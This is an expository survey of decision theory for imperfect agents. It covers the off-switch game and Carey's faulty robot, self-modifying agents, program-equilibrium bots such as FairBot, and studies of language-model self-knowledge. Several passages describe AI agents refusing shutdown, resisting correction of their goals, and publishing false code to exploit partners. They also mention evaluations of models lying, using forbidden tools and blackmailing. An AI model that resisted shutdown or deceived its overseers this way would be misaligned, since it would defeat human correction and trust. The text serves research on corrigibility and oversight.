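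The robot may not learn everything it needs from watching people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that when the same action is best for two different goals, an observer who sees it can remain unsure of the person's goal, however rational that person is. For instance, a robot that sees someone boil water can't tell whether they want tea or coffee, so it would still benefit from letting them decide.

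### Carey's objection

The robot in the off-switch game has correct beliefs about how likely each value of U is. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programming error makes those beliefs wrong. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action or a risky one whose value depends on what the human wants. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error.

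| | Risky action, first preference | Risky action, second preference | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | −50 | 1 |
| Value according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 | 1 |

The two preferences are equally likely. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because it expects at least 2. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the human has the second preference, so the human loses 50. This reduces the average result by 2.5, which is more than the human can ever gain.

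An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. A robot with a faulty reward function can learn exactly what the human prefers and still refuse to shut down, because it values the results wrongly. It is uncertain about the human's preference, but not about whether its reward function is correct.

The result improves if the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch. The human can then order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys. This gives 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot may foresee the shutdown and avoid any situation where the switch works.

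Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward leads even a robot with no faults to shut down instead of working. The designers could set the reward equal to what the robot expects from carrying on. The robot then leaves the switch alone if interfering with it would make the robot even slightly worse off, but interferes if there is a tiny benefit, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

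The robot would have a reason to defer if it also doubted its own calculations. Suppose it calculates that U is +10 but allows a 5% chance that a fault has misled it and U is really −20. Acting is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, while deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The robot should also defer to an imperfect overseer if she is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. A little self-doubt can therefore be enough to make the robot defer, but the designers have to anticipate the kind of error, and a fault might also remove the doubt.

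Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little of the system as possible. Ideally, a small, simple module whose code people can verify would override everything else. The rest of the system would need to have no incentive to remove the module, even if the system's goals were wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't show how to build one. The module resembles Yudkowsky's fixed rules, with the advantage that the agent can't reason its way out of obeying it.

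### Self-modification by imperfect agents

Rewriting its own code is the most drastic way for an agent to commit itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider agents that can replace their policies or goals at any time. They give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves, and discovers that it can also type a command that makes it value every outcome as highly as possible. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

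| Type of agent | How it evaluates a modification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have afterwards | It gives itself goals that are always satisfied |
| Ignorant | By its current goals, without considering that it will act differently | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its current goals, considering how it will act afterwards | It makes only harmless changes |

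The realistic chess player does not change its goals because it foresees that a version of itself satisfied with any outcome would lose games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent begins with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original goals in the situations it actually reaches. The proof assumes that neither the agent's rewards nor its observations depend directly on its self-modifications. Safety here means only that the agent preserves its original goals, so it will resist attempts to correct them if they are wrong.

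*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available by up to a small amount ε, and shows that self-modification can make its errors grow exponentially. The agent multiplies rewards by a factor γ for every step of delay, so a loss t steps ahead counts for only γᵗ as much today. It may therefore accept a modification that will cause a large loss later, because that loss counts for less than ε today. When it happens, the loss can be as large as ε/γᵗ, up to the total value available.

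Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01. The total value available, with later rewards counting for less, is then 10.

| Steps ahead | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 22 | 0.10 |
| 44 | 1.03 |
| 66 | 10 (everything) |

Errors in an agent's knowledge do not compound in this way. If an agent chooses perfectly but its reward function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose up to 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. It never makes a modification it judges harmful by its slightly mistaken goals, so it doesn't drift further from the right ones. This constant limit is reassuring only if the original error is small. The error in Carey's robot is large, and a perfect optimiser would preserve it.

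Tětek and colleagues calculated the worst case and don't predict that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. The deterioration also matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does, because the agent loses at most 0.01 by the standards it had at the start.

Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent would be more cautious about modifying itself if it knew that its choices were slightly unreliable, because the agent's reasoning about its errors could contain errors of the same kind. Designers could prevent errors from compounding by making the agent unable to modify itself, but then it could not repair its own faults.

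## Cooperating when the self-model may be wrong

In the twins' version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players know they are exact copies. An agent that can't read its own code can rarely be sure of that, so it has to guess how alike the two players are and use that guess to decide whether to cooperate.

### The imperfect twin

Suppose two players meet once, with these payoffs to the player choosing the row:

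| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The agent gives credence m to the claim that the other player runs the same program as it does, in which case both make the same choice. Otherwise the other player cooperates with probability c, whatever the agent does. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) compares these two values:

- cooperating: 3m + 3c(1 − m)
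- defecting: m + (1 + 4c)(1 − m)

The term 1 + 4c is the average payoff from defecting against a stranger, 5c + (1 − c). Cooperating is better when 2m is greater than (1 + c)(1 − m), which gives

m > (1 + c) / (3 + c)

If c is one half, the agent should cooperate when m is above 3/7, or about 43%. The threshold is one third if strangers never cooperate and one half if they always do. It rises with c because defecting gains 2 against a stranger who cooperates and only 1 against one who defects.

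Possible damage lowers m. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that a manufacturer installed the same program in both players, but thinks there is a 20% chance that a fault has since changed one of them. If a changed program is no more like the original than a stranger's is, m is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the agent should still cooperate when c is one half. If the chance of a fault is 30%, m is 0.42 and it should defect. Misjudging m near the threshold does little harm, though. An agent that puts m at 0.48 when its evidence supports 0.38 loses only 0.17 on average by cooperating.

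Causal decision theorists reply, as they do about exact copies, that the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's matching choice. The choices match because the players share code that was written before the game began. As in Newcomb's problem, causal theorists can accept that copies built to cooperate end up richer, but deny that this gives an agent already in the game a reason to cooperate.

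The builder's choice can have effects that the agent's choice lacks. If the other player can read the agent's code before acting, the builder's choice of code causally affects what the other player does.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each owner submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs that no owner would gain by replacing. In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It obtains its own code by quining. If both owners submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one owner submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that owner gets at most 1, so even causal decision theory (CDT) recommends submitting CliqueBot when the other owner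 does.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any combination of payoffs that the players could get by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so in one equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4 respectively. Reading code makes cooperation possible, but the programs' owners still have to settle on the same equilibrium.

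CliqueBot is also very fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two slightly different versions of it defect against each other. This would happen even if the versions differed only by a single extra space in the code.

### Cooperation by proof

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein et al., 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

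When two FairBots meet, it might seem equally consistent for both to cooperate or both to defect. Slepnev proved in 2012 that they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and let □ mean "is provable":

1. The second cooperates if it can prove that the first will, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
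3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true: □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Löb's theorem, which makes this cooperation possible, also prevents a proof-based agent from approving an equally strong successor.

The first step comes from reading the code, so each FairBot needs a complete and correct copy of its own program and the other's, and must be able to prove how both behave. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different formal systems, provided the systems share a core strong enough for the argument.

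An unlimited search for proofs never ends if there is nothing to find, so a real FairBot has to stop at some maximum proof length. Neither program has to trace the other's whole search, which it could not finish within its own limit, because the proof above uses only the rule that each program follows. That proof can therefore be much shorter than the search. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches and used it to show that such programs cooperate when their limits are high enough.

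FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this a waste, because many things in the world behave like unconditional cooperators without deserving anything in return. In their example, someone with a cold could think of the virus as "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse, but that's no reason to spread it.

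PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Proving the second condition for FairBot requires knowing that FairBot won't find a false proof that the defector cooperates. Arithmetic can't rule this out because it can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot assumes that arithmetic is consistent when it attempts the second proof. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against a program that always cooperates.

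### If the published code is not the code that runs

FairBot is guaranteed to be safe from exploitation only if its opponent runs the program it published. If an opponent publishes FairBot's code but runs a program that always defects, FairBot correctly proves that the published program would cooperate, then cooperates and gets 0.

Suppose the opponent publishes FairBot, but its machine defects regardless with probability e. An owner who submits FairBot gets 3(1 − e) on average. An owner who submits a constant defector gets 1, because a working FairBot also defects against it. FairBot is the better choice as long as e is below two thirds, so it can tolerate a high rate of accidental faults.

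Fraud is a bigger problem than accidents. A player that publishes FairBot and secretly defects gets 5 instead of 3, so e may be high unless somebody can check the machine. An honest agent with a damaged chip would do the same without knowing it. It would publish the code it believed it was running, and its partner's proof would be valid but about the wrong program.

### Replacing proof with confidence

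FairBot's argument relies on Löb's theorem, which no longer holds if "is provable" is replaced by "is more than 90% likely". An agent that reasons with probabilities therefore can't use the argument with that substitution. The theorem's proof combines statements, and two statements that are each 90% likely may have only an 80% chance of both being true, so confidence can drop below the threshold during the proof.

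Demski has proposed using a related result, Payor's lemma, that makes fewer demands:

if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x

Now let □x mean that both players are more than 90% confident of x, and let x be the statement that both will cooperate. Each player follows a rule: cooperate if you are more than 90% confident that □x → x. In words, the player must be confident that if both players expect mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation will happen. The argument runs as follows:

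1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well, since an "if" statement with a true second part is always true.
2. So players who are confident of x are at least as confident of "□x → x".
3. By the rule, they then both cooperate. This establishes that □x → x.
4. Both players can prove step 3, so both are confident of it.
5. By the rule, both cooperate.

Each player must be confident of whatever it can prove, and must consider everything a statement provably implies at least as likely as the statement itself. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, the argument doesn't require adding up doubts about separate statements. A reasoner with limited time will meet these two conditions only roughly, since it may not have noticed every implication.

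The lemma handles doubt about logic better than doubt about hardware. Step 3 assumes that both players follow the rule. If there is a 5% chance that one of the machines is running something else, the players can't prove step 3 about the machines. They can still prove that the two published programs would cooperate, but they must account for the 5% chance separately, as FairBot's owner does.

### Simulating the opponent

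Proofs about a program may be impossible to find if nobody understands how the program works, as with a large neural network. Running the program is often easier. A player that simulates its opponent never finishes if the opponent is simulating it too, but Caspar Oesterheld published a solution in 2019. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's move.

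When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually a simulated program cooperates without running another simulation. The program that simulated it copies this move, and so does each program above that, so both real players cooperate. On average, each player's choice needs (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 19 if ε is 0.05.

A constant defector gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. Occasional defection is more tempting, because the simulation that the copying program copies usually cooperates. With these payoffs, always cooperating is a best response only if ε is at most one third.

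Another advantage of these programs over CliqueBot is that they can cooperate with each other even when they work differently. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses this compatibility. For example, if FairBot cooperates with Oesterheld's simulating program, the simulating program is certain to cooperate, whether it acts immediately or copies FairBot. So a proof that the simulating program is certain to cooperate would make FairBot cooperate, which would make the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

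The method doesn't extend easily to three players. If every program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts almost two more on average, and the number may grow forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates the players with the beginning of the list removed, so that each simulation has fewer levels left, and responds to what the players did at earlier levels. These programs can achieve any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its minimum. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without a shared list, no simulation-based program can achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

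A simulation can reveal a bug in the file it runs. It can't reveal that the opponent is really running a different file, so Oesterheld's program is as vulnerable to false publication as FairBot is. It also has a weakness of its own, which is that small errors can build up along the chain of simulations. Suppose that every run, real or simulated, reverses its final choice 1% of the time. If z is the probability that a player cooperates, then

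z = 0.01 + 0.98 × (ε + (1 − ε)z)

The table gives the solution for three values of ε. The last column assumes no errors.

| ε | Average number of simulations | How often each player cooperates | Payoff to a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 66% | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 86% | 1.20 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 95% | 1.80 |

A larger ε keeps the chain short and limits the damage from errors, but it also lets defectors gain more. An owner who ignored errors would make ε as small as the computer allowed and would lose much of the cooperation.

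### A single number for similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) examines how much players need to know about each other to cooperate. Players rarely have full access to each other's code, and such access is awkward for neural networks because at least one network would have to process another at least as large as itself. The paper proposes instead that each player see only one number, measuring how differently the two players' policies make the present decision. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the players might estimate it from signs such as a shared code base.

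In the main example, the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Each owner submits a threshold, θ₁ or θ₂, and the player cooperates if the difference it sees is no larger than its threshold. The players see

|θ₁ − θ₂| + noise

where the noise is different for each player and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With thresholds of ½ and ¾, the real difference is ¼. The first player then cooperates with probability ¼ and the second with probability ½.

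If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose one owner lowers their player's threshold by a small amount d to defect more. This makes the player stricter and increases the difference it sees, so it defects with probability 2d. The opponent also sees the larger difference and defects with probability d. The first owner gains 2d from defecting more but loses 3d because the opponent cooperates less, for a net loss of d. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though neither player sees the other's code.

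Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, so the players might settle on cooperating half the time. Two players that always defect are in equilibrium too. The paper proves that with a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support the same range of cooperative outcomes as full access to code. It also proves that in symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, with a reasonable measure, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff.

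An agent with a poor self-model could use this method, because it needs a trustworthy comparison but never has to describe itself. Small faults do limited harm if the measure detects them. A fault that lowered one player's threshold from 1 to 0.9 would leave one player cooperating 80% of the time and the other 90%, whereas CliqueBot would stop cooperating altogether. But if the mediator compares the submitted policies and one machine runs a different policy from the one submitted, the resulting number is as misleading as false code. A mediator that tests the running machines would be safer, if they behave in the game as they do in the tests.

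Cooperating this way is an equilibrium, but it proved hard to learn. Two neural networks that started at random and were repeatedly trained to respond best to each other generally ended up defecting. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies did reach partly cooperative equilibria.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The methods so far rely on somebody providing code or a measure of similarity. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have to infer similarity from experience. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behavior.

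The agent can learn about others from its own choice because it is uncertain about itself. Suppose it considers itself equally likely to be running a program that cooperates or one that defects, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player runs the same program. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, so it cooperates. If it thought the two programs were unrelated, cooperating would be worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

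Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between an agent and its environment as

S = log [ w(policy and environment) / (w(policy) × w(environment)) ]

where w is the agent's prior probability. In the example, the agent gives probability 0.4 to both programs being cooperative, against 0.25 if they were unrelated, so S is about 0.68 bits. If S is zero for every universe, the agent acts like one that keeps separate beliefs about itself and the world. In repeated games, such agents approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium if their hypotheses include the truth.

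An EDT agent has to give every available action some probability, a requirement Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. Meeting this requirement doesn't guarantee that the agent's beliefs about unlikely actions are accurate.

### Discovering a copy

Meulemans and colleagues show how two identical agents might discover that they are identical. The agents play repeatedly, with the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 used earlier, and care only about the current round. Each starts with credence α that the other is an exact copy, and credence 1 − α that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same collection of policies as its own.

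With these payoffs, each agent cooperates once its credence in a copy is above one half. Suppose α is 0.2. Both agents defect at first. Let d be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far, given that its opponent did the same. A long run of mutual defection takes only one such policy if the players are copies, but two if they aren't. The credence in a copy is therefore

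α / (α + (1 − α)d)

When d falls to 0.2, this is 0.2/0.36, or about 56%. Having learned from defecting together that they are alike, both agents then start to cooperate and never stop.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If policies that always defect have a combined weight of 0.3, d never falls below 0.3, the credence never rises above 45%, and the agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. That is a reasonable argument for exact copies, but the example only allows agents to be identical or unrelated, and most real agents that resemble each other are somewhere in between.

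No one has to publish code here, so false code can't deceive the agent. But an impostor could defect in step with the agent until the agent began to cooperate, then defect again, leaving the agent with 0 in that round. Since the example uses only deterministic policies, the agent would conclude from a single mismatch that the other player isn't a copy and go back to defecting. A momentary fault in a real copy could end cooperation in the same way.

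### New kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player assumes that the others would act in the same way if it changed its own strategy. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives for agents that treat their actions as evidence:

- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions reveal. Those beliefs also correctly predict everything that actually happens.
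- In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share a rule for what would follow if one of them acted differently. For twins, the rule might be that the other twin would make the same change.

Mutual cooperation between twins in a single round can be an equilibrium of either kind, but it is never a Nash equilibrium. Since the agents are certain to cooperate, we have to define what would happen if one defected. Meulemans and colleagues use a sequence of beliefs in which both cooperate with probability 1 − δ and both defect with probability δ, and let δ shrink to zero. Under each of these beliefs, if one agent defects, so does the other. Taylor used a similar limit to solve the five-and-ten problem.

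In repeated games, the agents provably approach subjective embedded equilibria if their hypotheses include the true universe, and embedded equilibria if they also share the same beliefs. The subjective kind is much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in a general environment, where agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs.

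An agent might believe that doing anything unusual would show that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never do anything unusual and, like the agent that kept taking 5 in the five-and-ten problem, never find out that it is wrong. Its false belief is about what an action would reveal rather than what it would cause.

The general case also makes evidence and causation harder to distinguish. An agent that treats itself as separate from its environment can learn to cooperate with a twin by adopting the false belief that the environment copies its moves. It then behaves just like an agent that correctly believes it has a twin, so an observer who sees only their moves cannot tell which one understands its situation.

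The theory doesn't yet offer agents that anyone could build, because its ideal agents are incomputable and rely partly on a shared oracle to make consistent predictions about one another. Meulemans and colleagues supply a new oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of a mixture of programs that can also consult it. The researchers don't know how well the results hold when an agent only approximates these predictions.

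A damaged agent that still reasons correctly could learn about the fault from its own strange actions, because its hypotheses include universes in which it malfunctions. But if the damage affects how the agent updates its beliefs, the convergence theorem no longer applies.

### A test with learning agents

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a practical approximation of these agents. Each agent has a small neural network that predicts its own moves, its opponent's moves and the rewards. Before moving, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, and becomes more likely to choose moves that turn out well in the simulation. It then retrains the network on the games it has played.

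The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In half their games they met another learning agent, and in the other half a simple player that responded to the previous round with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities. They were not told which kind of opponent they faced. Across ten runs, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents trained only against another learner ended up defecting, as did agents that were told at the start which opponent they faced.

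The researchers traced the cooperation to a process that doesn't depend on recognising a similar agent:

1. Varied opponents taught an agent to work out how its opponent played and adapt during the game.
2. A new agent, trained against this adaptable one, learned to exploit it by pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. When two such exploiters met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced the result.

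Telling the agents whom they faced removed their need to adapt during a game, which was the pressure that led to cooperation. Less information about the opponent therefore produced a better outcome, the reverse of what happens in program games.

The experiment is weak evidence for the theory of embedded agents because its players meet repeatedly and can reward and punish each other, which allows cooperation even under ordinary game theory. Weis and colleagues also trained agents with a standard learning method that doesn't predict the agent's own future moves, and these too learned to cooperate in the mixed group. Two exploiters of this standard type moved towards cooperation at first when they played each other, but in some runs they later returned to defecting. A single round between near-copies, with no chance to retaliate, would better test whether an agent cooperates because it sees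 its own choice as evidence about the other's.

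## How well language models predict their own behaviour

Theories of choice usually assume that an agent knows some things about itself and not others. Researchers can test such assumptions on language models, which are programs that write text one word or word fragment at a time, using billions of numbers set during training. A model normally can't read those numbers while it answers, so, like a person, it has to describe itself without seeing its own code. Researchers can ask it what it would do, run it many times to see what it does, and even alter its internal workings as it runs.

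### What a fair test needs

A model might report its answer to a single question, how often it behaves in some way, or what is going on inside it. Each kind of report needs a control that shows how accurate an observer's report could be without inside information.

| What the model reports | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer to one question | The second character of its reply | Another model that has studied the same record of replies |
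| Its rate of a behaviour | How often it drops a correct answer when a user objects | The same question about AI systems in general |
| Its internal state | Whether someone has altered its processing | Trials with no alteration, and a report that comes before any visible effect |

An accurate self-report alone doesn't show that a model has privileged access, which means knowing itself in a way that outsiders can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without watching their own behaviour. By contrast, a model that correctly calls itself a neural network may only be repeating something from its training.

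Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can say correctly whether he has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of a program can often learn what it will do by running it.

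Song and Lederman's team applied this standard to a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged its own temperature, which they counted as introspection. Song and Lederman's team asked four models for factual or "crazy" sentences. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. The models judged their own settings no more accurately than other models did.

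### Early evidence for self-knowledge

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues asked models to predict their own replies to hypothetical prompts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did fairly well. But when two decision rules suited a situation equally, no model was much better than chance at predicting which it would follow.

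In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own replies. As a control, they trained other models on the same data to predict those features. The first models predicted their own replies more accurately than the other models predicted them, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of privileged access.

They suggested that a model might simulate its reply internally before answering. This would explain why the trained models often failed when the reply was long, since a model probably can't simulate a long reply in one pass through its network. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them, and the training did not clearly improve their scores on Laine's other tests.

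In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways and then asked them to describe themselves. A model trained to choose risky gambles described itself as risk-seeking, and one trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure. The second model may have relied on links between insecure code and descriptions of it in its original training text. That explanation is less plausible for a later experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two models to weigh the features of each option according to randomly generated weights. The models could report these weights without seeing any of their own choices, and could not have learned them from earlier text.

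### Comparing a model with its near-copies

A model may predict its own behaviour better than another model does simply because the two models are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing models with near-copies, including versions of one model that differed only in their random initialisation. They tested 21 openly available models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

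The first experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It measured each model's preference from the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, and also asked the model which sentence was better. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have matched its own probabilities more closely than they matched a near-copy's.

Models gave mostly correct answers whether judged by their stated preferences or by the probabilities they assigned, but the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.25. The probabilities of near-copies of a model matched its stated preferences about as well as its own probabilities did, and once the analysis accounted for similarity between models, a model had no advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, which asked which of two words was more likely to come next, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences.

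Song and colleagues' finding doesn't refute Binder's, because they did not train their models to predict themselves and could not test closed commercial models. But it weakens Binder's evidence, because the models in Binder's experiment were compared with less similar ones. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, but thinks this comes from access to their own learned concepts and needn't involve any awareness of their own processing.

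### Predicting the effect of a different question

Decision theory often asks what an agent would have done in a slightly different situation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested models on thousands of such questions. In one example, the model Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", which does not affect how the code runs, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

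Researchers trained each of two models to predict whether a given edit would change its behaviour. Both improved, even on types of prompt not in their training, and did about as well as a stronger model that saw only the transcript. The researchers then trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on records of their own and each other's behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that either had privileged access to its own behaviour.

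The models got better at answering hypothetical questions about themselves by using a record from which an outsider would have learned just as much. This counts against the view of one of Slepnev's commenters that an agent able to answer such questions must know how it functions.

### Noticing tampering

Lindsey distinguishes self-modelling from introspection. A model models itself when it predicts what it would do in some situation, as in all the experiments above except the one on temperature. It introspects when it detects its current internal state. Its report of that state must be accurate, must depend on the state, and must not be something the model could infer from reading its own output. The model must also register the state in some way before putting it into words.

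To test introspection, Lindsey altered models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The method, called concept injection, works as follows:

1. Record the activations when a prompt asks about a certain word, such as "dust", and subtract the average for other words. The remainder represents the concept.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its processing, and ask whether it notices one.
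3. Add the recorded pattern to the model's activations while it answers.
4. Count a success only if the model coherently reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identifies the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the best strength and place in the network. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain its successes. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, but then said that the ocean remained calm.

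These experiments come close to testing whether an agent can detect its own corruption. The model usually missed the tampering even though it had been warned. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. A report of tampering was therefore good evidence, but silence was not. Suppose a model thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has altered it, and it would notice 20% of alterations. If it notices nothing, the probability falls only to

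(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, sometimes inventing a reason for it. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect. The model was apparently checking an internal trace of what it had been about to say, which Lindsey had falsified. An agent in the cosmic-ray problem would have the same weakness if a ray altered its memory of what it chose.

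### Predicting rates of behaviour

An agent deciding whether to trust or restrain its later self needs to know how often it behaves in a given way. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the largest test of how well language models know this about themselves. Its nine evaluations covered demographic bias, exam accuracy, giving in to a user who disagrees, choosing wrong answers that score more points, using forbidden tools, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, passing customers on to a human, and serious misconduct such as blackmail.

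The researchers tested six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model with its reasoning mode on and off, making twelve entries in total. In every evaluation, they measured each model's behaviour in a range of situations. In the test of giving in to users, for instance, each exam subject was one situation, and they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They then calculated how well predictions correlated with the differences between situations, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no relationship.

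| Information available | Who predicts | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | An outside model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
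| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody (a simple average) | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The figure of 0.35 may exaggerate how well others did, because it averages several models' answers, which cancels out some of their errors. A fairer comparison is between how well each model's answers correlate with its own behaviour and how well they correlate with other models' behaviour. With the exact items, these correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, so the answers contained almost nothing specific to the model.

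In some of the tests, self-knowledge could add little to a model's predictions. In the exam test, models found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to each model. In the airline tests, the model-specific share reached about 97%, but models saw only the start of a long interaction, so they may have predicted poorly because the rest was hard to foresee. The test of demographic bias has neither problem, since its questions are short and models differ a lot. On that test, models' answers about themselves and their answers about AI agents in general each had a correlation of 0.26 with their actual behaviour.

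A record of past behaviour was useful for prediction, as the design of Self-AIXI assumes, but an outside model made better use of the same record than the model itself did. An agent may therefore do well to record its actions and let another agent interpret the record.

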